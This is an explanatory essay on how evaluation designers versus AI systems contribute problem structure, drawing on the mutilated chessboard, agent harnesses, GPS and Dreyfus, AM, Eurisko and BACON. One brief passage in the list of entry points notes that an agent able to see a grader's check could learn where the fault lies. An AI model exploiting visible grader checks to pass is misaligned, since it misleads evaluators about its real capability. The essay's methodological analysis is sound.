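# How much problem structuring is done by designers and how much by models in AI capability evaluations

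## What it means to structure a problem

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers and regulators use these tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations considering a system use them to find out whether it can automate particular jobs (*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). The result is usually a number, such as the percentage of tasks solved, and readers tend to treat that number as a property of the model.

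A model's score also depends on work that people did before the model started. They picked the tasks, worded them, chose the form in which the model receives information, and wrote the software it runs in. Some of these decisions supply part of the solution. The size of that part varies from test to test and can't be determined from the score alone.

The vocabulary for evaluating agents (models that act over many steps, using tools) is fairly settled. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide for engineers, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at it, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks that many teams run to compare results. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its actions and controls when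 it stops. Anyone who shapes the evaluation beforehand, by writing a task, benchmark or harness, counts as a designer. Anthropic notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together, and one model can score very differently under two harnesses.

Official guidance on this point is still limited. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from NIST, the US standards institute, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves agent evaluations to other documents, partly because scaffold design raises separate questions.

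The rest of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of problem solving, mostly from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described problem solving as search. *AHA!* (Kaplan, 1988) summarizes this view: a solver moves from state to state by applying operators, and rules of thumb help the solver choose which operator to apply. A problem space consists of the states a problem can be in, the moves between them, and the test for having reached the goal. A representation is the form in which the problem is put to the solver, and it determines what the solver can notice and do. A decomposition divides the problem into subproblems or steps. Restructuring means replacing one representation with another that makes the solution easier to find, which is roughly what the Gestalt psychologists called insight.

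In *Human Problem Solving*, Young (2022) retells Newell and Simon's account, in which difficulty depends on the size of the problem space and on how strongly the task suggests the best space to search. The designer of an evaluation influences both.

### The chessboard with two missing corners

Cutting two diagonally opposite corner squares off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two adjacent squares, so 31 dominoes have the right area. Can they cover the board?

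The obvious approach is to search for a covering, where each state is a partly covered board, each move places one domino, and the goal is a board with no gaps. The cut board has 108 places where a domino can lie, and there are about 10^27 ways to choose 31 of them. Nearly all of these choices contain an overlap, and a well-designed program rejects them early. But the board can't be covered, and a single failed attempt doesn't prove that, so the program has to rule out every possibility.

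Any domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners of a chessboard share a colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, and no tiling exists. The proof compares two numbers instead of searching through arrangements. Colouring arguments also work on many other tiling problems, as *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) points out, whereas a brute-force search settles only the particular board it is run on.

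Computer scientists like the puzzle because they can give it to a machine without the colours. McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, wrote it as a set of logical sentences and conjectured that it would be very difficult for automatic provers. He used fifteen axioms, none of which refers to black or white, to number the rows and columns, describe which neighbouring squares share a domino, and stop dominoes from sticking out over the edge.

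Later results supported the conjecture. In 2018 an international competition for SAT solvers (programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true) included boards from 15 × 15 to 20 × 20, with one true-or-false variable for each possible domino placement. Heule, Kiesl and Biere report in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* that no solver finished the two largest within 5,000 seconds. The failure on the 19 × 19 board is more striking because simple counting shows that the board can't be tiled. Without two of its corners it has 359 squares, an odd number, and dominoes can only cover an even number. Many of the solvers are based on resolution, a rule that combines two logical clauses into a third, and resolution proofs for this family of puzzles grow exponentially with the size of the board.

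A better representation helps only a solver that can use it, so whether giving the solvers the colours would have helped depends on the solver. One can write the colours into the formula by requiring at least one domino on each of the 32 white squares and at most one on each of the 30 black ones. A method that can add inequalities then derives that there are at least 32 dominoes and at most 30, which is a contradiction. The colours don't help resolution, because the coloured formula is only a subset of the clauses it already had.

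People and language models do have those moves, which is why wording matters so much for them. Suppose the task is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover an 8 × 8 grid with two opposite corners removed. A second version adds that the grid had 32 black and 32 white squares and that both missing squares were black. This wording doesn't state the argument, but it supplies most of the insight, because the solver only has to subtract the missing squares and notice that each domino covers one square of each color. Even calling the grid a "chessboard" hints at the coloring.

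McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, calls a solution creative if it involves concepts that appear neither in the statement of the problem nor in the general knowledge surrounding it. By that definition, the same proof can be creative as an answer to the first version of the problem but not to the second. The definition applies to solutions rather than solvers, and it separates creativity from difficulty. *Insight Problem Solving* (2012) similarly distinguishes insight problems from "move problems", which come with a clearly defined representation and leave only the search to be done. Mentioning the colours in the problem statement brings an insight problem much closer to being a move problem.

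### Where a designer can add structure

Wording is one entry point among several.

- *Choice of task.* SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives agents issues that people reported in popular Python projects, and runs tests on the repair. Somebody has already noticed that the software misbehaves and described how. The agent never has to discover that there is a problem.
- *Wording.* In the candle problem, people must fix a candle to a wall with matches and a box of tacks; the trick is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf. Kaplan reports an experiment by Glucksberg and Weisberg in which everyone succeeded when the picture labelled the box, tacks, candle and matches separately. With no labels 85% did, and with the single label "tacks" 77.1%.
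- *Representation.* A web-browsing agent can receive a page as text or as a screenshot. Anthropic found text more efficient for summarising Wikipedia and screenshots more efficient for finding a laptop case on Amazon. A benchmark that fixes one format makes some of its tasks easier and others harder.
- *Moves and tools.* A chessboard solver that can only place dominoes has to search. Add a function that returns the number of free squares of each colour, and most of the proof is one call away.
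- *Subgoals.* "Say which colours a domino covers, then count the squares of each colour, then compare" is a decomposition that reduces the puzzle to three easy exercises.
- *Feedback and grading.* One of Anthropic's illustrative tasks, the repair of a login flaw, includes a check that the agent opened a file in the authentication folder. An agent that could see this check, or collect partial credit from it over repeated attempts, would learn where the fault lies.
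- *Memory.* A harness can carry forward the model's own list of failed tilings. It can also insert a reminder, written by a person, that colouring often works on tiling problems.

Designers' decisions about what counts as a solution can also lower a score. Some tests in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, assumed a file path that the instructions never gave, so an agent could write a working script and still fail. In another case, the model Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader marked it wrong.

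*Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) argues that a system cannot change a representation that its designers chose in advance. The claim fits a resolution prover, which works on the clauses it receives, better than it fits a language model. A language model given a description of a plain grid can change the representation by colouring the squares in its intermediate reasoning, if the harness allows such reasoning.

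### Help for this problem, help for any problem, and training

A colour-counting function and a code interpreter are both tools, but they affect the meaning of a score very differently. The function is task-specific structure because it encodes something about how this kind of problem is solved. The interpreter is general-purpose support, which encodes nothing about the particular problem. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the same tool would help with an unrelated task. An interpreter would still be useful for a tax calculation, but a counter of black and white squares would not.

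General and task-specific support can be hard to tell apart in practice. When engineers have tuned a set of tools against one benchmark for months, each tool may look general even though the set as a whole is specific to that benchmark. It also matters who fills a general tool. An empty notes file is general-purpose support, and if the model works out the colouring trick and writes it there, the structure is the model's own, but if a person writes the same sentence there, the structure is the designer's.

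A model can also draw on what it learned in training, which the evaluation's designer did not supply and the model did not work out on the spot. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* argues that people solve many of the insight problems for AI models, and that models can report the answers to famous ones because the solutions are described all over the web. Something similar happens with people. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) found that chess experts did better on the mutilated board but had less of an "aha!" experience. A model that recites the colour proof has learned it, which is enough for many practical purposes, but reciting it is weak evidence that the model can restructure a problem nobody has restructured before.

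A variant makes for a better test. Kun (2011), in *Tiling a Chessboard*, removes a single corner and asks whether tiles of three squares in a row can cover the remaining 63. The usual colours no longer give an easy proof, since a tile may cover two white squares and one black or the reverse. Three colours do it. Paint them in repeating diagonal stripes, with the missing corner as a stripe of its own, and every tile covers one square of each colour. Twenty-one tiles therefore need 21 of each, but the cut board has 20, 21 and 22. A solver who has only memorised "count black and white" gets stuck here, while one who has understood why colouring works can invent the new pattern. (The puzzle has been online since 2011, so by now a correct answer may be recall as well.)

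Sometimes people and machines both help structure a problem. Heule and colleagues found a second short proof of the original puzzle, this time without colours. When one horizontal domino lies directly below another, two vertical dominoes could cover the same four squares, so a solver can rule out the horizontal pair without losing any solution. Ruling out this pattern and one other shrinks the search exponentially. The researchers spotted the idea while reading proofs that a modified solver had generated, though that solver was not good at the puzzle. They then wrote a dedicated program to rule out the two patterns everywhere, and an ordinary SAT solver did the remaining search. Producing a proof for a 50 × 50 board took about a second. "A SAT solver proved the 50 × 50 case" would be true, but it would omit the modified solver's part in revealing the idea and the researchers' part in recognising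 its value and applying it.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

When people learn whether the supplied structure raised the score, they often assume they have also learned whether the model could have found that structure itself.

Evaluators can settle the first fairly directly by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the help and comparing the results. Suppose a model solves the chessboard puzzle in 10% of trials from the bare wording and in 90% when the statement mentions the colours. Under those conditions, mentioning the colours raised the success rate by 80 percentage points. But the model can find the argument without that hint, since it does so in one trial out of ten. Over ten independent trials from the bare wording, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, which evaluators call pass@10. Whether one success in ten attempts counts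 as the model's own depends in part on who picks out the good attempt.

Complete failure without the help can be misleading. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials, the usual cause is a broken task. The help may then have supplied something any solver would need, such as a missing file path, which repairs the task without giving away any of the answer.

If help with structure doesn't change a model's performance, the model may already have had the structure, or it may have been unable to use it, as resolution was unable to use the colours. Results from people can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem*, a study of 168 people, hints about where to search and hints about how to see the problem had little effect on solution rates when given separately. This result does not show that the solvers didn't need the structure.

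Answering the second question requires trials in which nobody supplies the structure, on problems whose solutions the model is unlikely to have seen, with enough attempts and enough room to work. Even then, one clean success shows that the model can find the structure, but a failure shows only that it did not find it with that harness and budget.

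## The General Problem Solver and Dreyfus's objection

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began writing a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. They wanted one method that would work on many kinds of problem, so they built the method into the program and wrote down the facts about each task separately. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gives an early account of it. This separation makes GPS a convenient first case for dividing credit between designers and program, because anyone can read a task description and see what people put into it.

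### How GPS worked

GPS works with objects, operators and differences. Its objects are the states of the problem, such as logical expressions. A difference is a way in which the current object does not match the goal, and a table lists the operators that might reduce each kind of difference.

The method, means-ends analysis, runs in a loop. GPS compares the current object with the goal, picks the most important difference, looks it up in the table and tries an operator listed there. If the operator doesn't fit the current object, GPS sets up a subgoal of changing the object until the operator fits. Then it compares again.

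*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a reference page on the program, gives a short example from logic in which the task is to turn "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

1. R stands on the left and should stand on the right. For a difference in position the table suggests rule 1, which lets the two sides of an "and" or an "or" swap places. That gives "(if not-P then Q) and R".
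2. The left half now has an "if … then" where the goal has an "or". The table suggests rule 5, which exchanges "or" and "and" by adding negations. Rule 5 doesn't fit an "if … then", and making it fit would mean removing the very difference GPS is working on, so GPS drops the idea. It tries rule 6 instead, which rewrites "if A then B" as "not-A or B", and gets "(P or Q) and R".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. Rule 1 swaps them, and the expression matches the goal.

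There is very little searching here. The table narrows the choice at every step, and people wrote the table.

### What the user had to supply

Ernst and Newell (1969), in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, ran a later version of the program on eleven tasks, including symbolic integration, sentence parsing, and the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. For each task, a person had to write down the starting object, the goal, the operators, and the conditions for using them. The person also had to list the differences worth noticing, rank them by difficulty, and fill in the table connecting differences to operators.

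Any solver needs the start, the goal and the operators, since they are the rules of the puzzle. The differences, the ranking and the table are advice on how to solve it, so they are task-specific structure.

The Tower of Hanoi, another of the eleven tasks, shows how much that advice can contain. A stack of discs has to move from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and no disc may rest on a smaller one. The obvious differences to use are which discs are on the wrong peg. If the user ranks the largest disc as the most difficult, GPS works on it first, clears the smaller discs out of its way as subgoals, and never has to move it again. This is the standard recursive solution, so whoever ranked the discs had already found the strategy. With the ranking reversed, GPS would put the smallest disc in place first and then have to move it repeatedly.

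### Sorting the twelve logic operators

The best-known objection to GPS came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed the programs of the time and argued that people did the intelligent part of the work before the machine began. His clearest example is a planning method added to GPS. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) described the method in *The Processes of Creative Thinking*.

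The logic tasks came with twelve operators. Newell, Shaw and Simon classed eight as "essential" because they make large changes to an expression, such as turning "P or P" into "P". They classed the other four as "inessential" because they make small changes, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". They called the distinction purely pragmatic. Once they had sorted the operators, the program could plan as follows.

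1. Strip the start and the goal down to the features that essential operators change. "P or Q" becomes (PQ), with the order of the letters irrelevant.
2. Solve the stripped-down problem, using essential operators only.
3. Go back to the original problem and use each intermediate result of the plan as a stepping stone, filling the gaps with whatever operators they need.

One of their test problems shows what the sorting contributes. The task is to get from "(if R then not-P) and (if not-R then Q)" to "not (not-Q and P)". A full proof takes seven steps. Without the connectives, the negations and the order of letters, the start is (PR)(QR) and the goal is (PQ), which takes only three steps. The first two extract (PR) and (QR), and the third chains them through R to get (PQ). Of the other four steps in the full proof, one turns a conditional around so that the chain links up, and three rewrite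 "if P then Q" into the form the goal requires. Each of these four steps uses one of the four inessential operators.

If ten moves were possible at every step, there would be ten million sequences of seven moves but only a thousand of three. GPS didn't search blindly, so the real saving was smaller, but it also came from shortening the sequence.

The plan can also fail. In the simplified version, (PQ) reduces to (P) because one operator lets the solver drop half of "P and Q". But "P or Q" also simplifies to (PQ), and P doesn't follow from it. When a plan fails this way, the program has to discard it and look for another. The sorting is a guess about which details can be left until later, and it was a good guess for problems of this kind.

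Dreyfus points out that the description of the actual program starts only after the paragraph that sorts the operators. The programmers had done the sorting themselves, and he equates this with what the Gestalt psychologist Max Wertheimer called insight, a grasp of the essential structure of a problem. One of Wertheimer's examples in *Productive Thinking* (1945) is finding the area of a parallelogram. A child who has memorised the construction gets lost when the figure is turned on its side. Another child sees that the triangle sticking out at one end would exactly fill the gap at the other, and can then find the area whichever way the figure is turned. For Dreyfus, dividing the operators into essential and inessential took the same kind of insight, and without it GPS was capable only of "a blind muddling through".

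Dreyfus found further support in a record of someone solving a logic problem aloud, which Newell and Simon had compared with a run of GPS. One operator has two forms, one for concluding A from "A and B" and one for concluding B. The person used both forms together, while GPS went through a separate cycle for each. The person also later corrected an earlier step, and Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in GPS corresponded to this. Dreyfus took both episodes as signs that the person understood what the operators were for. The mismatches were real, but one person's remarks are limited evidence for that interpretation.

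Some AI researchers had already reported similar limits in their own programs. Dreyfus quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who wrote that a pattern-recognition machine could get an adequate set of features only from a human programmer.

### What the argument establishes

Dreyfus's argument is right about who did what in this program. By their own account, Newell, Shaw and Simon did the sorting, and the planner relied on it. More exactly than Dreyfus put it, the important human contribution was deciding that connectives, negations and order could be left until later. Once that was decided, a program could do the sorting by trying each of the twelve operators on expressions stripped of those features and listing the ones that change nothing.

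Dreyfus also wanted to show that no program could make that decision. He conceded that the slow progress of the early 1960s couldn't prove this, because no one could say how much clever rules of thumb might achieve. So he argued from a regress. If a second program did the sorting for the planner, it would have to tell essential operations from inessential ones to structure its own task. Either a programmer or a third program would have to supply that distinction, and the third program would have the same problem.

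Sorting operators doesn't have to take the same kind of understanding that the sorting is meant to provide, and the regress starts only if it does. There are 2^12, or 4,096, ways to divide twelve operators into two classes. A program could try every division on a set of practice problems and keep the one that led to proofs fastest, without anyone telling it which operators mattered. People would still have written the instruction to keep the fastest division, but that instruction encodes nothing about logic, so it counts as general-purpose support. With hundreds of operators the method would be hopelessly slow, but the regress was supposed to show more than slowness.

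Dreyfus has a better answer for problems whose goal is unclear. He says that people often start with only a sense that something is unsatisfactory, and learn what they wanted by finding what relieves that feeling. A program that keeps whatever works fastest can't begin until somebody has defined "works". This limits the reply, but it doesn't help Dreyfus with the logic problems, which have an exact goal, and it doesn't apply to any benchmark that comes with a grader.

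The philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed Dreyfus's later book for The New York Review of Books in 1973, questioned whether telling the essential from the inessential is a separate human method. He argued that solving a complex problem consists in finding out what matters, so to say that machines can't do this is only to say that they can't solve such problems, without explaining why. On the regress, he accepted that human understanding must come to rest in facts about how people simply go on, but he saw no reason why those facts couldn't be explained, or why a machine couldn't have some weaker version of them.

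Williams's point weakens the claim of impossibility, but it makes dividing the credit between people and program more important. If finding what matters is part of solving a problem, then people who do this for the program have solved part of the problem, and a score that credits everything to the program overstates what it did.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's AI group, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complains that Dreyfus took difficulties Newell and Simon had reported for particular programs and declared them obstacles for every possible program. He calls one version of this mistake the "unthinkable fallacy", which is to conclude that no procedure exists because one can't think of any. Dreyfus had argued, for instance, that a computer can't settle a word's meaning from its context, because the meanings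 of the words in the context also need settling. Papert answers with the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation alone gives the value of x or y, but the two are easy to solve together.

Papert argues that telling the essential from the inessential takes knowledge. He asks whether a program plays bad chess "because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer". A fair test would compare programs with people who know about as little, such as a chess program with a beginner. Papert was sure the program would win. Dreyfus himself had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and then lost to one that Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT.

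Papert also separates four reasons why a project might fail: the task may be impossible for any finite machine, or the project may lack the theory, the money, or enough capable people. He thought that a mildly intelligent robot would need a great deal of knowledge, and that money and people were therefore the main constraints. The programs Dreyfus discussed were small, and no one could tell from their failures which of the four reasons applied.

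This is a good answer to the claim that no program could do it. It is less useful for dividing credit, because Papert's remedy for a program that lacks knowledge is to give it more, and somebody has to provide that knowledge. A person who tells a planner which operators are essential has provided some of it, and deserves part of the credit for the planner's success.

### Programs that did some of the sorting

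Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that nobody had even tried to suggest how a machine could do this structuring. Over the next three decades several people wrote programs that did some of it.

Eavarone and Ernst (1970) wrote a program that took a description of a task and looked for a good set of differences for GPS to use, a ranking of them, and the table linking them to operators. Users had previously written all three by hand. The program relied on a condition Ernst had worked out for when the GPS method will succeed, which is roughly that operators that remove an easier difference must never bring back a harder one. The Tower of Hanoi meets this condition when the largest disc ranks as hardest, since moving a small disc leaves the larger ones where they are. People still supplied the states, the operators, and the condition that defined a good ranking.

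Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS (1974) planned for a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. To push a box through a doorway, the robot needs a pushable box and an open door that joins the right rooms, and it must be standing next to the box. ABSTRIPS first made a plan that accounted for only the most critical conditions, then added the others level by level. A person wrote the operators and a rough ranking of the conditions, and the program used that ranking to work out the levels. If a short plan could bring a condition about once the more critical ones held, the program treated that condition as a detail. Otherwise, it moved the condition up.

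Knoblock's ALPINE, from the early 1990s, did not need to be given the ranking. It analyzed the operators to determine which conditions could affect which others, then arranged the conditions in levels so that filling in the details of a plan would never undo anything settled at a higher level. On the Tower of Hanoi, it produced one level per disc with the largest at the top, which is the ranking that GPS's users had to supply.

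ALPINE is strong evidence against the claim that no program could separate the essential from the inessential. No regress appeared, because the procedure at the top was a fixed test that applies to any set of operators. But the result depended on how people had written those operators. If the description treats each disc as its own kind of thing, ALPINE separates the levels by disc size, but if a single operator moves any disc and a single condition covers all their positions, the whole puzzle falls into one level.

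These programs also only ranked or dropped features already in the description. The proof for the chessboard with two missing corners depends on colour, so a program can't find it by dropping features from a description that never mentions colour.

### Changing the representation itself

Amarel (1968), in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, showed how much redescribing a problem can reduce the search for a solution. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on any bank where there are missionaries. Tracking the six individuals and the boat separately, each on one bank or the other, gives 2^7, or 128, arrangements. Since it doesn't matter which missionary or cannibal is which, counting heads is enough, and the number falls to 32 (zero to three missionaries on the near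 bank, zero to three cannibals, and the boat on either side). The safety rule leaves only 20, in which either the missionaries are all on one bank or each bank has equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals. Amarel then developed several more descriptions, combining crossings into larger moves, until there was hardly any search left.

He made these changes himself, on paper, to study what a program would have to do. Ernst and Newell's GPS received the same puzzle already expressed as counts, so the reduction from 128 arrangements to 32 had happened before the program started.

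Hayes and Simon moved the starting point further back with UNDERSTAND, a program they described in 1974. It read a puzzle in ordinary English and built the objects and operators that a GPS-style solver needs. One of its texts concerned a tea ceremony in which the participants hand over tasks according to strict rules, and underneath the story was the Tower of Hanoi. UNDERSTAND therefore did a job that GPS's users had always done by hand. Hayes and Simon supplied its knowledge of grammar and of general ideas such as sets, lists and relations, and the puzzle's author supplied a text that stated every rule. The program built its representation by following the wording. It didn't go on to ask whether a different representation would make the puzzle easier, which was Amarel's question. (Experiments in which people receive differently worded versions of one puzzle come later.)

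Much of Dreyfus's case rested on problems less tidy than a puzzle text. Simon (1973) called these problems ill structured, and argued that no real boundary separates them from well-structured ones and that there is no reason to think they need a new kind of process. For example, an architect designing a house begins with a few loose requirements. Working on one part of the design brings other requirements to mind, and at any moment the architect faces a small problem that is fairly well defined. Simon added that many problems usually treated as well structured are better regarded as ill structured, since they become well structured only while someone is preparing them for a solver.

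That last remark is close to what Dreyfus had said about the twelve operators. Simon and Dreyfus agreed that preparation is a large part of the work, but disagreed about whether a program could do it. Simon argues that one could by outlining how such a system might operate, but no program in the paper demonstrates this.

Simon later studied the preparation directly, in people. *In Search of Insight* (Kaplan and Simon, 1990) used the mutilated chessboard and varied how strongly the board suggested that neighbouring squares come in pairs. One group saw a blank grid, another saw coloured squares, a third saw squares labelled "black" and "pink", and a fourth saw squares labelled "bread" and "butter". The rules and the question were the same for every group.

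The bread-and-butter group solved the puzzle about twice as fast as the group with the blank grid and needed fewer hints. The other two groups fell in between. "Bread" and "butter" contain no more information than two colours do, but people are used to colours on a chessboard and tend to ignore them. The two words are odd enough to attract attention, and they also suggest a pair. A designer can therefore help a solver without adding any facts, by making one feature easier to notice. The experimenters gave hints to people who were stuck, so the times measure how long people took with help and don't show how many would have found the proof alone. One graduate student in chemical engineering spent 18 hours on the puzzle and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it.

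Kaplan and Simon described insight as a search among possible representations, and asked what keeps that search from being endless. The most useful general rule they found was to notice what stays the same across failed attempts. Someone who keeps trying to cover the board keeps ending up with uncovered squares of the same colour, which makes it easier to think of counting colours. Because the rule is general-purpose, a person could teach it to a solver without giving away this puzzle. But it only helps if the solver has a feature to notice. A solver can see the repeated colour on a coloured board, but one with a blank grid must first think of colouring the squares.

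## Early programs for discovery and analogy

GPS worked on problems that people gave it. From the mid-1970s, several researchers wrote programs meant to discover mathematical concepts, scientific laws, winning designs or analogies. Critics examined these programs much as Dreyfus had examined GPS, looking for the point at which a person had already made the discovery. Several of the researchers replied in detail, and one gave a numerical estimate of his own share of the credit.

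### AM and the route to prime numbers

Douglas Lenat wrote AM for his doctoral thesis, which he finished in 1976. AM began with elementary concepts and looked for new ones worth studying, with no set problem to solve. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat's 1977 conference paper, describes a starting set of about one hundred incomplete concepts and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb (he later counted 243). These concepts came from the theory of finite sets and didn't include numbers. AM kept a list of small tasks, each with a priority and the reasons for doing it. It took the highest-priority task and ran the relevant heuristics, which could fill in a concept, create a new one or add more tasks.

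One chain of steps led from lists to prime numbers.

1. AM had a test for whether two lists are equal: their first items must match, and what remains of each list must be equal too. Few lists passed, so a heuristic called for a looser test. AM deleted the condition about first items, which left a test for whether two lists have the same length.
2. It replaced every list with a standard list of the same length whose items were all alike. These standard lists behave like the whole numbers.
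3. Joining two of them is addition, and further combinations of operations gave multiplication.
4. A heuristic recommended studying the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication finds a number's divisors.
5. Another recommended looking at extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. Only the number 1 has one divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes.

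Nobody had given AM the concept of a prime. But the advice in steps 4 and 5 is what an experienced mathematician might tell a student, and it is good advice partly because it has worked before. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat described heuristics as "compiled hindsight". AM's rules may therefore have been known mathematics in another form rather than general advice about discovery. Lenat raised and rejected this possibility, and regarded his next program as a test of it.

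Ritchie and Hanna (1984) compared Lenat's claims about his program AM with what his thesis revealed about it. They complained that its techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance, which made it hard for others to build on the work. For instance, they couldn't tell how AM used the rules that suggested new tasks, or how some of the rules could have run as printed.

Lenat conceded many of these points and said that most of Ritchie and Hanna's guesses about the details were right. His corrections matter more for dividing credit between designer and program. The 243 rules in the thesis corresponded to about 150 in the code, some of them very large. The control loop was as simple as he had claimed, but some of the rules were complicated. The code fragments that Ritchie and Hanna found most obscure were central to how AM worked, because those fragments wrote and tested small programs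 in Lisp, the language AM used. A reader of the thesis could therefore list the heuristics and still miss a main source of the results.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) examines where those results came from. The heuristics had steered AM towards fruitful topics, but AM could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Part of the explanation, which Lenat had also given the year before in *EURISKO*, was the language. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp and made new concepts by editing the code. McCarthy built Lisp with close ties to the foundations of mathematics, so a small edit to the code for a useful concept often produced another useful concept. In step 1, for example, deleting one condition turned equality into sameness of length. When Lenat applied the same kinds of edit to heuristics, they almost always produced useless rules.

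This is a strong reason to give the representation some of the credit. In this domain, Lisp placed many good concepts within one edit of each other, even though it looks like general-purpose support and McCarthy didn't design it to help a program find primes. After learning how AM had benefited from its representation, Lenat built the same advantage into the next program by hand, designing a new language in which small edits to a heuristic would also tend to make sense.

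### Eurisko's fleets

That program, Eurisko, had its best-known success in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, in which each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships and the fleets fought. The rules filled more than a hundred pages, and fleet design decided most battles. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which allowed around 10^50 different ships and even more possible fleets.

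Lenat reports that he had to add 146 concepts by hand, each about half a page long, covering such things as weapons, kinds of damage and how to run a battle. Three were heuristics for managing a simulated battle, for example by working out when one side was bound to win. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to the one the game's designers had calculated to be the best, and the operations for altering it.

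Eurisko then simulated a battle between two fleets, listed the differences between them, and wrote rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles and used those that held up to guide the next alterations. The first alterations were random, but later ones followed the patterns in the results, which favoured more numerous, smaller ships with heavier armour. Present-day program-search systems also alter candidates and keep those that score well.

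Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty large ships. In a typical first exchange, the opponent sank 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost five. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

Eurisko won the tournament, the organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast ships that had no armour. A general rule carried over from the first year: the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not quite at it. Most of Eurisko's other discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

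Besides preparing the program, Lenat reviewed its results after every twelve hours or so of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. That comes to roughly a hundred reviews over 1,300 hours. On this basis he split the credit for the win "about 60/40 % Lenat/EURISKO". He also wrote that the program had come up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, and that neither of them could have won alone.

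Lenat's figure is a judgement, which he justifies by the regular culling. He doesn't say whether the 60% also covers the 146 concepts and the starting fleet, and he doesn't report a run without the culling. He says the errors he caught would have wasted a great deal of time before Eurisko corrected them, which suggests that part of his contribution was speed. If so, it is less clear that the program would have lost without him.

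There is better evidence that Lenat hadn't simply given Eurisko the winning design. Nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game or seen it played before the first tournament, and Eurisko's starting fleet resembled the fleets it later beat. The journalist George Johnson reported that Eurisko had found its design principles itself, with some help from Lenat. That description is fair if "some help" can include more than half of the work.

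Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later confirmed those ratings. It found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat also revised some of its finds afterwards, for instance by replacing a slow factoring method with a fast one.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

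Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Herbert Simon developed BACON at Carnegie Mellon University to look for laws in tables of numbers. Its best-known result was Kepler's third law, that the square of the time a planet takes to orbit the sun is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun.

A simple version of the program needs three rules. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. If a quantity stays the same in every row, it reports a law. The table below gives the distance D and period P of three invented planets, in convenient units.

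| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so BACON computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two to get D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. BACON finds the law in three steps, using no rules about planets or cubes.

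Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that BACON and similar programs start from hand-coded representations, so the hard part is done before the program runs. They argued that this leaves out high-level perception, the process of making sense of a mass of data at a conceptual level. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, and had once tried to explain the spacing of the planets by nesting regular solids inside one another. Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*, a student's selection of sentences from the paper, quotes their description of BACON's world as one of "hand-picked, pre-structured data". Whoever made the table put distance and period together because they already knew from Kepler that the two were related.

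Finding a law can still take considerable work once the data are in a table. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Qin and Simon report giving 14 people the planetary distances and periods without labelling the columns or saying where the numbers came from. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close.

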